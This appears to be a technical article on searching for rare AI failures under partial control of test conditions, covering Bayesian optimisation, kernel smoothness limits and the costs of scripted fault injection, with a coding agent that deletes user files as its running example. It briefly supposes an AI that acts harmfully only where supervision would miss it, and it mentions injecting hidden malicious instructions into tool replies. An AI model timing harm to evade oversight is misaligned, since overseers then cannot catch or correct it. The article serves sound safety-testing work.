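# Searching efficiently for rare AI failures when only some test conditions can be controlled

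## The testing problem: set conditions, chance conditions and cost

Testing for rare failures means searching for circumstances in which a system that nearly always works does something harmful. Engineers test aircraft collision-avoidance software, robots and automated vehicles this way, and researchers now do the same for language models, which generate the text in chatbots and coding assistants. In all these fields, testers control only some of the test conditions. Someone testing a driving system on a track can choose where to park an obstacle but not what the weather will be. Someone testing a coding assistant can write the task but can't control what the file server returns, unless they replace its reply with a scripted one. More control usually costs more, and the budget is limited.

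Rare failures matter because AI systems are used so heavily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day. Developers' pre-release evaluations are far smaller, typically hundreds to thousands of queries according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Rare failures may also be deliberate. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, notes that a system that intends to subvert human supervision may act harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will fail to catch it.

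### Conditions, control sets and budgets

A test condition is anything about a test that can vary and may affect whether the system fails, such as the wording of the prompt, the files in the working directory or a tool's reply. A settable condition is one whose value the tester can choose, possibly at a cost. A chance condition takes a random value in a given test. Many conditions can be either. For example, a tool's reply is a chance condition when the real tool answers, but the tester can set it by replacing the tool with a script. The control set is the set of conditions the tester chooses to set in a given test, with the rest left to chance. A test with an empty control set is a natural test.

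The idea of giving each control set a cost comes from Tay, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Cost-varying Variable Subsets*. One of their motivating examples is a farm looking for the soil that gives the largest crop. The farm can plant in whatever soil is available and accept its nutrient levels, or pay for manufactured soil and fertiliser that fix some of them. In their formulation, the tester has a list of permitted control sets, each with a known cost. Each test's cost comes out of a fixed budget, and testing ends when the remainder cannot cover the next test. Hoang, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization for Unknown Cost-Varying Variable Subsets with No-Regret Costs*, instead treat the cost of each control set as random, with an average that the tester has to learn. This is probably closer to testing AI agents, whose runs vary a good deal in length.

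Testers usually set a tool's reply to an agent by fault injection, which *SSCBench* (2026) describes as introducing a controlled error while the agent interacts with its environment. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a workbench that does this one reply at a time. It first runs the agent against its real tools and records every response. It then reruns the agent on the recorded responses, replacing one, at a call the tester picks, with a timeout, an out-of-date record, a hidden malicious instruction or one of nine other faults. Once the agent makes a call with no recorded response, the real tools respond again. The tester therefore sets only one reply, and what the agent sees afterwards depends on what it does next. As *SSCBench* points out, later tool calls may expose the injected error early, late or never, so two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can still differ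 in what the agent could have known.

The running example is a much simplified version of this. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code through external tools) works on a fixed task and meets one tool error, which can be any of 500 equally likely kinds. The agent carries on harmlessly after 499 of these, but the remaining one leads it to delete the user's files in half of the runs where it occurs. The tester does not know which error that is. A natural test, in which the error comes up by chance, costs 1 unit, and a test with a scripted error costs 5. The two control sets are therefore the empty set and the set that contains the tool error. The figures are invented for easy arithmetic, but it is reasonable for the scripted test to cost more because somebody has to write the fault, and a method like that of Mazumder and Lia needs a clean run before the faulted one.

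### Failure rates, at fixed conditions and on average

Let $x$ stand for the conditions the tester sets and $w$ for those left to chance. The failure rate at fixed conditions, $p(x, w)$, is the probability that the system fails given $x$ and $w$. It can lie between 0 and 1 because a language model normally picks each word at random, so repeating the same test can give a different result. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability when the test is a single query, and they found many queries for which it was below 0.01 but not zero. For other tests, the failure rate is close to 0 or 1. When Mazumder and Lia re-ran 36 of their scenarios with the same recorded tool responses, every pass or fail result was unchanged.

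What a user experiences is an average. The deployment distribution $\pi$ gives the probabilities with which conditions occur in real use, and the averaged failure rate at settings $x$ is

$$F(x) = \int p(x, w)\,\pi(w)\,dw .$$

For a finite list of chance conditions, the integral becomes a sum. In the running example, a natural test leaves the tool error in $w$, and the averaged rate is $\tfrac{1}{500}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{499}{500}\times 0 = 0.001$. Scripting the error moves it from $w$ to $x$, which leaves nothing to average over, and the rate is 0.5 at one setting and 0 at the other 499. Both 0.5 and 0.001 are correct failure rates for the same agent, so a failure rate means little unless the reader knows which conditions the tester set.

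Repeated use also makes a failure more likely. If uses are independent and the average failure rate is $F$, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ uses is $1-(1-F)^n$. For the coding agent, this is about 63% after 1,000 uses.

The weak point of any averaged rate is $\pi$, which somebody has to supply. Real tool errors are far from equally likely. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) estimated their relative frequencies from 57,240 discussion threads in the public code repositories of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. Of the 14,829 threads that described a failure, 10,393 concerned an explicit error message and 233 a delayed response. The paper cautions that these are shares of reported incidents, not failure rates in operation, and that such threads over-represent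 persistent, reproducible faults. Any error in $\pi$ carries over to the averaged rate. If the dangerous tool error made up 2% of all errors instead of 0.2%, the coding agent's averaged rate would be 0.01, ten times higher, even though the agent itself had not changed.

The formula also assumes independence. Tay and colleagues take each chance condition to vary independently of the others, with a known distribution, but tool faults are not always independent. Iannillo and colleagues include a class of intermittent faults that come in bursts, so an error on one call makes an error on the next more likely. The set conditions can also influence the chance ones, since an agent with a different task calls different tools and meets different errors. The average then has to use the distribution of $w$ given $x$, which is harder to obtain.

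### Finding one failure, finding the worst settings, estimating the rate

Testers use the same vocabulary for three aims that call for different searches.

A developer looking for a bug to fix needs only one failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this task falsification, which means finding any course of events that makes the system violate its specification. ("Black-box" means that the tester can run and observe the system but does not use knowledge of its internals.) The search can stop at the first failure, such as a deleted file. It does not show how common the failure is, but the developer does not need to know that to fix the bug.

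A developer deciding what to repair first, or which combinations of task and tool to block, wants the settings with the highest failure rate. Finding them means maximising $F(x)$ over both $x$ and the choice of control set. A single deletion is compatible with a failure rate of 0.5 or 0.05, so telling the two apart takes repeated tests at the same settings. Controlling more conditions can raise the highest rate the search can reach, because the average failure rate over $w$ never exceeds the rate at the worst value of $w$.

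Corso and colleagues define a related task, most-likely failure analysis, that is easy to confuse with this one. Its goal is to find the most probable course of events that ends in failure. Suppose an automated car fails nine times in ten on black ice in fog and once in ten on a wet road. Ice and fog are the worst settings, but the most likely failure may well be on a wet road, because roads are so often wet. In their formal set-up, the circumstances completely determine the outcome, so the failure rate under fixed conditions is always 0 or 1, whereas for language models it is routinely somewhere in between.

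Somebody deciding whether to release the system needs to know its failure rate in deployment, averaged over everything that varies in real use. The direct method is to run $n$ natural tests and count the failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the true rate is well below $1/n$, the count is almost always zero, so the tester cannot tell a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Corso and colleagues survey an alternative for rare failures, importance sampling, in which the tester draws tests from a distribution that favours failures and reweights the results to the deployment distribution.

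A search built for one of these aims can serve another badly. Falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). In the running example, a search that found the deletion error and used its remaining tests there would measure the rate of 0.5 very well but miss any second dangerous error. If a tester ran 100 scripted tests and saw 40 deletions, the 40% failure rate would reflect how the search chose its tests, not how often the agent fails in use.

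*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a method which maps the whole distribution of failures will also find individual failures along the way, and that the most likely failure is then easy to compute from the map. This is a case for treating estimation as the main task, and it seems right when the budget can cover the space. When the budget is small and the tester only needs to find one bug, mapping the whole distribution would use tests on coverage that nobody needs.

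### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is the standard method for finding the highest value of something when every test is expensive. It uses a surrogate model, a quick-to-run statistical model fitted to past tests, to predict the outcomes of untried tests and estimate how uncertain those predictions are. A formula called an acquisition rule uses both to score candidate tests, and the tester runs the one with the highest score.

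The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process. In a review of 110 studies that tuned robots and control systems on real hardware, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, found only one that used something else. A Gaussian process treats outcomes at nearby conditions as correlated. Write $z = (x, w)$ for the full conditions of a test and $f(z)$ for the unknown quantity of interest. Before any test, the model assigns $f(z)$ a normal distribution at every $z$, with some starting mean (here zero) and variance. A function called the kernel, $k(z, z')$, says how strongly the values at two points go together. A common choice is

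$$k(z, z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale $\ell$ sets how fast it falls. At a distance of one length scale the correlation is 0.61, at two it is 0.14, at three 0.01. A long length scale amounts to the assumption that $f$ changes slowly, so that one test is informative about a wide neighbourhood.

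After $t$ tests with outcomes $\mathbf{y}_t$, the prediction at any point $z$ is again a normal distribution. Tay and colleagues give its mean and variance as

$$\mu_t(z) = \mathbf{k}_t(z)^\top(\mathbf{K}_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}_t(z)^\top(\mathbf{K}_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(z).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_t(z)$ lists the correlations between $z$ and each past test, $\mathbf{K}_t$ is the matrix of correlations among the past tests, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise in a single outcome. The mean is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with more weight on tests close to $z$. The variance is the starting variance minus the reduction from past tests. With a single past test whose outcome is $y$, the formulas simplify to $\mu = \frac{k}{1+\lambda}\,y$ and $\sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1+\lambda}$,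 where $k$ is the correlation between that test and $z$. If $k$ is near 0, the mean stays near 0 and the variance near 1, as they would be without the test.

The acquisition rule that recurs most in work on partly controlled tests is the upper confidence bound,

$$u_t(z) = \mu_t(z) + \beta\,\sigma_t(z),$$

the predicted mean plus a multiple of the predicted standard deviation. A point can score highly because the model predicts a high value there or because little is known about it, and $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

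Here is one turn of the loop, with invented numbers. A tester can set how long a tool takes to reply, from 0 to 60 seconds in steps of 10, and measures a severity score, a graded measure of how close the test came to failure. The tester has rescaled the score so that 0 is an average result and 1 a typical deviation from it. Two tests are in: a delay of 10 seconds scored −0.5, and a delay of 40 seconds scored 1.0. With a length scale of 10 seconds, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$, the formulas give these values (rounded after the calculation):

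| Delay (s) | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.28 | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| 10 (tested) | −0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 20 | −0.16 | 0.81 | 1.46 |
| 30 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 2.10 |
| 40 (tested) | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1.51 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 2.19 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 2.11 |

The highest bound is at 50 seconds, so the tester runs that test next. The best predicted mean is at 40 seconds, but its bound is lower because another test there would add little information. With $\beta = 0.5$, 40 seconds would have the higher bound and the tester would repeat that test. Suppose the test at 50 seconds scores 1.6. When the tester adds this result to the data and recomputes, the predicted mean at 60 seconds rises from 0.12 to 0.85 and its bound becomes the highest, so the tester tries 60 seconds next. This continues until the budget runs out. If some conditions are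 left to chance, the rule has to use the bound averaged over $w$ and account for the cost of each control set.

Regret is the usual measure of how well such a search does. It is the gap between the best achievable value and the value of what the search chose. If the true maximum were 2.0 and the test at 50 seconds had a true value of 1.6, its regret would be 0.4. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved that for many common kernels the total regret of the upper-confidence-bound rule grows more slowly than the number of tests, so the average regret per test goes to zero. The proof requires the true function to be about as smooth as the kernel implies.

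According to Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, the method is best suited to continuous functions of at most about 20 variables, with up to a few hundred tests and Gaussian noise whose variance is the same everywhere. For robots, Stenger and colleagues report that tens of experiments may suffice when fewer than ten parameters remain to be tuned. They recommend the method for expensive, noisy tests because refitting the model takes computing time at each step, and that time grows with the cube of the number of tests.

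A kernel suits delay because delays have an order, but the 500 tool errors in the running example have none. If the length scale in the table above were 1 second, testing one delay would not help predict the others. Every untested delay would have a predicted mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a bound of 2, so the rule could not rank them. The tester of the coding agent has the same problem with the tool errors, unless some description of the errors places the dangerous one close to others that nearly cause a failure.

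## Why a rare failure rate is harder to search than a smooth score

The search over delays worked because every test returned a number. A score of 1.0 at 40 seconds raised the prediction at 50 seconds, and that prediction determined the next test. Suppose instead that the tester could see only whether the agent had deleted the user's files, and that this happened once in 1,000 runs. The first hundred tests would probably all pass, whatever the delay, and the surrogate model would have almost nothing to learn from.

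### What a pass reveals

Each test shows only whether the system passed or failed, not the failure rate $p$. If each test at fixed conditions fails with probability $p$, then 100 tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. This is 0.905 if $p$ is 0.001 and 0.9999 if $p$ is 0.000001. Although these rates differ by a factor of 1,000, a tester who initially thought them equally likely would give the lower one a probability of only 52.5% after 100 passes.

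The formula for repeated use also gives the chance of at least one failure in $n$ tests, $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, $n$ must be about $3/p$, or roughly 30,000 tests when $p$ is 0.0001. A pre-release evaluation of 1,000 queries would miss a failure that rare about nine times in ten.

Measuring the rate takes far more tests than seeing one failure. The observed failure fraction has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which shrinks slowly as $n$ grows. Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026), in *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, work through the case of $p = 10^{-7}$, which is realistic for the memory cells in a chip, where millions of cells all have to work. Bringing the standard deviation down to a tenth of the rate takes about a billion samples. The same formula gives the last column here:

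| Failure rate | Chance that 100 tests all pass | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure | Tests to measure the rate to about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.366 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 29,956 | about 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | about 3 million | about 100 million |

A search for the worst settings also has to compare failure rates. Suppose one prompt fails at a rate of 0.001 and another at 0.002. The tester needs about 12,000 tests of each prompt for the difference to be twice its standard deviation. If each test returned a severity score instead, and the two prompts' average scores differed by one standard deviation of the noise, 8 tests of each would be enough. This reduction in testing is the main reason to use a severity score when a suitable one exists.

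### Small failure regions

So far the conditions were fixed, but the tester also has to find the conditions under which the system fails. This gets harder as the failure region fills less of the test space. If every settable condition is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the system fails only inside a box of side 0.05, the box fills $0.05^3 = 0.000125$ of the space with three conditions and about 0.0000003 with five. Random testing would take 8,000 tests on average to hit the first box and 3.2 million to hit the second. Bayesian optimisation usually runs for a few hundred tests at most, and 300 random tests would have a 3.7% chance of hitting the three-dimensional box and about a 0.01% chance of hitting the five-dimensional one.

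These figures apply if the failure depends on all five conditions. If it depends on only two and occurs at any value of the other three, the region fills 0.0025 of the space and a random search finds it after 400 tests on average. So it helps to know how many conditions a failure depends on, even before knowing which values trigger it.

A failure can also be rare in use even when it occupies a large part of the test space. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* includes a two-dimensional test problem in which 34% of uniformly placed tests fail. Those failures lie where the deployment distribution has very little weight, so plain Monte Carlo sampling, which draws its tests from that distribution, produced no estimate in an experiment that allowed up to 252,500 samples. The paper's own method could place tests anywhere, and its estimate settled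 after roughly 100. Setting conditions works well in this case because the tester can go to the unusual part of the space and find plenty of failures there. In the paper's other two artificial problems, the failure regions still fill about 5% of the space, which makes them much easier to find than a box of side 0.05 in five dimensions.

With a target that small, the surrogate model has no trend in the outcomes to follow. The Gaussian process's predicted mean is a weighted sum of past outcomes, so if a pass is coded as 0 and a failure as 1, the mean is 0 everywhere while every test has passed. The predicted variance depends on where the tests were, not on their outcomes. The upper confidence bound is then just $\beta\sigma_t(z)$, and the rule always picks the point with the highest predicted variance. Until the first failure, Bayesian optimisation therefore only spreads tests evenly, in a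 sequence the tester could have written down before running any of them.

Refitting the kernel's parameters to the data at each step, which Buckingham and colleagues describe as the usual practice, can make the search even worse. When every outcome is the same, a constant function fits the data perfectly, so the best-fitting length scale is infinite. With $\lambda = 0.1$, 100 passes would then reduce the standard deviation to 0.03 at every untested point, and the model would assign almost no probability to a failure existing anywhere. A tester can prevent this by putting a prior or an upper limit on the length scale, but must base that choice on knowledge of the system, since the passes contain no information about the length scale.

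Researchers in materials science face a similar problem when they look for compounds with exceptional properties. *tidyHEBO* (2026) describes the objective in such problems as changing sharply in a narrow region and giving little information elsewhere. It compares several optimisers on two of these problems. On the harder one, a search for rare thermoelectric materials, two established Bayesian optimisers did substantially worse than the ZoMBI family of methods, while the paper's own optimiser did about as well as that family. Better optimiser design therefore does help in searches for rare targets. However, each test in these problems returns a measured property of a material, and even a poor material's value gives more information than a pass does in a test for AI failures.

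### The smoothness assumption behind the guarantees

Theorems showing that regret vanishes need some limit on how sharply the unknown function can change, since otherwise a narrow peak could always lie undetected between the tests. The usual limit is a bound on the function's norm. Every kernel has a space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel, $\sum_i a_i k(\cdot, z_i)$, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(z_i, z_j)$. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains that the norm is large when the function takes large values or is not smooth.

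Tay and colleagues assume that the norm is at most a known number $B$. It enters the search through the multiplier in the upper confidence bound,

$$\beta_t = B + \sigma\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \log\frac{m+1}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most that $t-1$ tests could reveal about the function, $m$ is the number of control sets and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If the true norm is larger than $B$, the supposed upper bound may lie below the true failure rate, and the rule may dismiss the very settings it should test.

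Whether a narrow failure region has a finite norm is a short calculation. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a mixture of waves of different frequencies $\xi$. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, give the norm in this form:

$$\lVert f \rVert^2 = \int \frac{|\hat f(\xi)|^2}{\hat k(\xi)}\,d\xi .$$

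The integral is finite only if the function has little content at the frequencies where the kernel has little. The kernel used for the delays, the squared-exponential kernel with length scale $\ell$, has the transform $\hat k(\xi) = (2\pi\ell^2)^{d/2} e^{-2\pi^2\ell^2\lVert\xi\rVert^2}$ in $d$ dimensions. Now take a failure rate shaped like a Gaussian bump of height $h$ and width $s$, centred at $c$:

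$$f(z) = h\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-c\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right), \qquad |\hat f(\xi)| = h\,(2\pi s^2)^{d/2} e^{-2\pi^2 s^2\lVert\xi\rVert^2}.$$

Squaring the second expression doubles its exponent, and dividing by $\hat k$ adds the kernel's exponent back:

$$\frac{|\hat f(\xi)|^2}{\hat k(\xi)} = h^2\,\frac{(2\pi s^2)^d}{(2\pi\ell^2)^{d/2}}\; e^{-2\pi^2(2s^2-\ell^2)\lVert\xi\rVert^2}.$$

If $2s^2 > \ell^2$, this dies away at high frequencies and the integral is finite. Otherwise, the integral is infinite. A Gaussian bump therefore has a finite norm only if

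$$s > \frac{\ell}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \lVert f\rVert^2 = h^2\left(\frac{s^2}{\ell\sqrt{2s^2-\ell^2}}\right)^{d}.$$

With the length scale of 10 seconds from the delay example, a bump 10 seconds wide has norm $h$, one 8 seconds wide has norm $1.10h$, and one 7.2 seconds wide has norm $1.64h$. At 7.07 seconds the norm is infinite. Limiting the delays to a bounded range doesn't remove this threshold, because Minh (2012), in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proves a condition that amounts to the same threshold for any test space with an interior, bounded or not.

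The tester can restore the assumption by choosing a shorter length scale, but then the tester learns about a smaller neighbourhood from each test. Suppose the failure region is a bump with $s = 0.025$, about the size of the box above. The length scale then has to be below 0.035. Covering a five-dimensional space with points one length scale apart would take about 18 million tests.

If the failure rate has infinite norm, the tester loses the guarantee, but the search may still succeed. Under the squared-exponential kernel, even a non-zero constant function has infinite norm, a known result that *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) extends to many other kernels. An agent that failed at a rate of exactly 0.01 under all conditions would therefore break the assumption, though a Gaussian process could fit that rate easily. Functions drawn at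 random from a Gaussian process with this kernel also fall outside the kernel's space with probability one, according to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. Whether the search fails depends on whether tests outside the failure region give any hint of it.

Other kernels allow narrower regions, within limits. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) proves that all functions in the squared-exponential kernel's space are real analytic. A real analytic function that is zero over any stretch of an interval is zero over all of it, so no length scale allows a rate that is exactly zero outside the failure region. Matérn kernels, which have an adjustable smoothness parameter $\nu$, do allow such a rate if it rises smoothly enough from zero, and a larger $\nu$ requires a smoother rise. None of these kernels allows a sudden jump, because their spaces contain only continuous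 functions.

### What no search method can avoid

The failure of one set of theorems would matter less if a cleverer algorithm could get round it. Scarlett and colleagues show how far that is possible, by working out how many tests any algorithm needs even when the norm bound holds. They consider a family of functions that are close to zero except for one peak, placed at a different spot in each function. If the peak has width $w$, about $(1/w)^d$ positions fit into the space, and a search that must succeed on every function in the family has to find out which position is the right one. For an average regret of at most $\epsilon$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of tests must grow at least as fast as

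$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)^{d/2} \text{ (squared-exponential)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)^{d/\nu} \text{ (Matérn)}.$$

The first formula gives a much smaller number of tests because the squared-exponential assumption excludes most narrow peaks. The peaks in that proof are not Gaussian, so they can have any width, but their norm grows extremely fast as they narrow. Ignoring constants, a ratio $B/\epsilon$ of 100 would have to rise to 100 million to allow a peak half as wide. Under a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 2.5$, it would have to rise less than sixfold. The Matérn bound is therefore probably more realistic for rare failures. With five conditions and $\nu = 2.5$, it implies that doubling $B$ quadruples the number of tests needed.

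*Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025) finds that always testing where the predicted variance is highest matches the polynomial dependence on $B$ in these lower bounds. The upper confidence bound rule also tests where the variance is highest while every test passes. Spreading tests evenly is therefore reasonable when there are no clues at all, and a tester who wants to do much better needs information from elsewhere.

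Systems that work in stages may be even harder to search. *Regret Bounds for Noise-Free Cascaded Kernelized Bandits* (2022) studies chains of functions in which each stage's output is the next stage's input. In a chain of $m$ stages, if each stage after the first can magnify differences by a factor of $L$, a failure peak of given height and norm bound can be narrower by a factor of about $L^{(m-1)/\nu}$. With five stages, $L = 2$ and $\nu = 2.5$, the peak can be about 3 times narrower, which in five dimensions gives it about 256 times as many possible positions. An agent that makes many tool calls in sequence arguably resembles such a chain, because a slightly odd early reply can change everything that follows, but nobody knows what $L$ would be for a real agent.

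Testers do not normally know $B$ or the right length scale either. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) proposes trying a sequence of candidates, with each candidate for the norm about 2.7 times the previous one, and proves a regret bound for the resulting search. Testers therefore do not have to guess the values correctly in advance. The method still requires a finite norm at some length scale. It also cannot identify the right candidate while all tests pass, because one that is far too smooth fits the results just as well.

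### Noise that changes with the rate, and the choice of scale

Bayesian optimisation works best when the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, according to Frazier's tutorial. The variance of a pass/fail result instead depends on the failure rate $p$. It is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a rate of 0.5 and about 0.001 at a rate of 0.001. The noise shrinks as failures become rarer, but the rate shrinks faster. The standard deviation of one test equals the rate at 0.5, but is about 32 times the rate at 0.001 and 1,000 times the rate at 0.000001.

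The theorem of Tay and colleagues still holds here, because it only needs noise whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and pass/fail noise qualifies with $\sigma = 0.5$. But this value describes the worst case and makes the search very cautious. Resolving a difference of 0.001 takes on the order of $\sigma^2/0.001^2$ tests, which is 250,000 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 1,000 with the actual noise at a failure rate of 0.001. To use the smaller figure, a tester has to know the noise at each point, but that noise depends on the unknown failure rate.

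A separate problem arises when the surrogate model represents failure rates on a linear scale. A normal distribution with mean 0.001 and standard deviation 0.03, for example, has almost half its probability below zero, but a failure rate cannot be negative. A kernel fitted on this scale also treats all small rates as the same. Rates of 0.000001 and 0.0001 differ by a factor of 100, but the absolute difference between them is about a thousand times smaller than that between 0.5 and 0.6, which differ by a factor of only 1.2.

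Buckingham and colleagues therefore work with the logarithm of the failure probability, because they consider its order of magnitude more important than its exact value. Their second reason is that, when failures are very rare, nearly every simulated case lies far from the failure threshold, so the estimated probability is almost flat and an optimiser has no useful gradient to follow. Importance sampling in their calculation restores the gradient. However, their tests return a continuous performance measure, so they know how far each case was from failing.

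*Bayesian Safety Validation* handles pass/fail results by modelling the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the method first replaces a pass with a small number $\epsilon$ and a failure with $1-\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were 0.01, every pass would enter the model as a rate of 0.01, whether the true rate was 0.001 or 0.000001. The logit scale keeps predictions sensible across many orders of magnitude, but it doesn't make a pass more informative about the true rate. The model also starts with a logit of zero, or a failure rate of 0.5, at every untested point. This is a sensible way to express ignorance in the paper's test problems, but a starting value of about −6.9 would be closer to the truth for a system that is expected to fail once in 1,000 runs.

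When testers control only some conditions, they have to average the failure rate over the conditions left to chance. A tester who models logits or logarithms of the rate must convert the predictions back to rates before averaging, because averaging first can give the wrong average. Suppose a chance condition takes two equally likely values, with failure rates of 0.5 and 0.000001. The average failure rate is 0.25. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.0007, which is about 350 times too low.

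### The cost of finding the dangerous tool error

The running example has no smoothness, so the value of control is easy to calculate. Each natural test uses 1 unit of budget and fails with probability 0.001, so finding the first failure takes an average of 1,000 tests and 1,000 units.

Now suppose the tester scripts the errors, at 5 units a test, without knowing which is dangerous. The best plan is to test each error once, in random order, and start again from the top if all 500 tests pass, because a pass makes an error less suspicious than the ones still untested. The dangerous error is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so its average position is 250.5. Since it causes a failure only half the time, the tester goes through the whole list without success once on average before the round that finds it. The expected number of tests is $500 + 250.5 = 750.5$, at a cost of about 3,750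 units. For a list of $m$ suspects that includes the dangerous error, with a failure rate of $q$ for that error, the general formula is

$$m\,\frac{1-q}{q} + \frac{m+1}{2}.$$

If the tester can narrow the list to ten suspects, this comes to $10 + 5.5 = 15.5$ tests, which cost 77.5 units.

| Search | Average number of tests | Average cost | Cost for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural tests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
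| Scripted errors, all 500 | 750.5 | 3,752.5 | 11,000 |
| Scripted errors, ten suspects | 15.5 | 77.5 | 220 |

Scripting alone saves only a quarter of the tests, because it only stops the tester from drawing the same harmless error repeatedly. Since each scripted test costs five times as much as a natural one, scripting alone is more expensive overall. With these figures, control is worthwhile only when the tester has information about where to look, though that information can be quite rough. Scripting breaks even with natural testing at 133 suspects, so ruling out about three quarters of the errors is enough.

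The list can also help without being certain to include the dangerous error. Suppose the tester goes through a list of ten suspects up to five times, using up to 250 units, and then falls back on natural tests. This uses fewer units on average than natural testing from the start if the list has at least a 22% chance of including the dangerous error. A list of ten errors picked at random would have a 2% chance. An engineer who knows which errors leave the agent's location in the file system unclear might well do better than 22%, as might a severity score or a classifier trained on earlier near misses.

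In the example, a blind sweep through all 500 errors would beat natural testing if each scripted test used less than about 1.33 units. The example also makes all errors equally likely. If the dangerous one made up fewer than about 1 in 1,900 of the errors in real use, natural tests would take so long to reach it that the blind sweep would use fewer units. *Bayesian Safety Validation* had the same advantage in its problem with a large but improbable failure region. Natural testing would do better if each run contained ten independent tool errors instead of one and the agent carried on after each harmless one. The first failure would then take about 100 natural tests to find.

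The balance also shifts toward scripted tests once the tester has seen a failure and knows which error caused it. Measuring the agent's averaged failure rate to about 10% would take 99,900 natural tests. Measuring the failure rate for the known error to the same precision takes 100 scripted tests, or 500 units. If the error's share of all errors is known, multiplying this rate by that share gives the error's contribution to the averaged rate. The other 499 errors remain unmeasured. In this example, then, a tester who doesn't yet suspect a particular error should start with natural tests and switch to scripted ones after the first failure. Tay and colleagues recommend the same order in general, using control sets that require fewer resources to explore and those that require more to concentrate on the settings that look worst.

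## Choosing which conditions to set and which to leave to chance

In the running example, the coding agent's tester can script only one condition and so has two control sets to choose from. A tester who can also set the task and the files in the working directory has eight, and one who can set ten conditions has 1,024. Before each test, the tester has to decide which conditions are worth setting and what values to give them.

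### Partially specified tests

*Bayesian Optimization with Partially Specified Queries* (Hayashi, Honda and Kashima, 2022) introduced a form of Bayesian optimisation in which the tester chooses a control set for each test. This version has no penalty for controlling conditions, but it may restrict the tester to certain control sets. Hayashi's doctoral thesis, *Information Exploration and Exploitation for Machine Learning with Small Data* (2021), illustrates the same problem with the example of ordering an airfoil from a manufacturer. The customer specifies a few features, such as the chord length, and learns the others when the airfoil arrives.

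After each test, the tester sees both the outcome and the values that chance produced, so the surrogate model receives the full conditions $(x, w)$. A test with chance values is then as informative as a scripted test with the same conditions. The assumption that the tester sees these values is realistic for a coding agent, because the log of a run contains most of what the tools returned.

The aim is to find the control set and settings with the highest average outcome. Without costs, a tester never has a reason to choose a control set that another available set contains. Suppose control set $J$ contains everything in control set $I$ and something more. For any settings $x_I$,

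$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_I] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_J]\,\big|\,x_I\,\big] \le \max_{x_J}\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_J].$$

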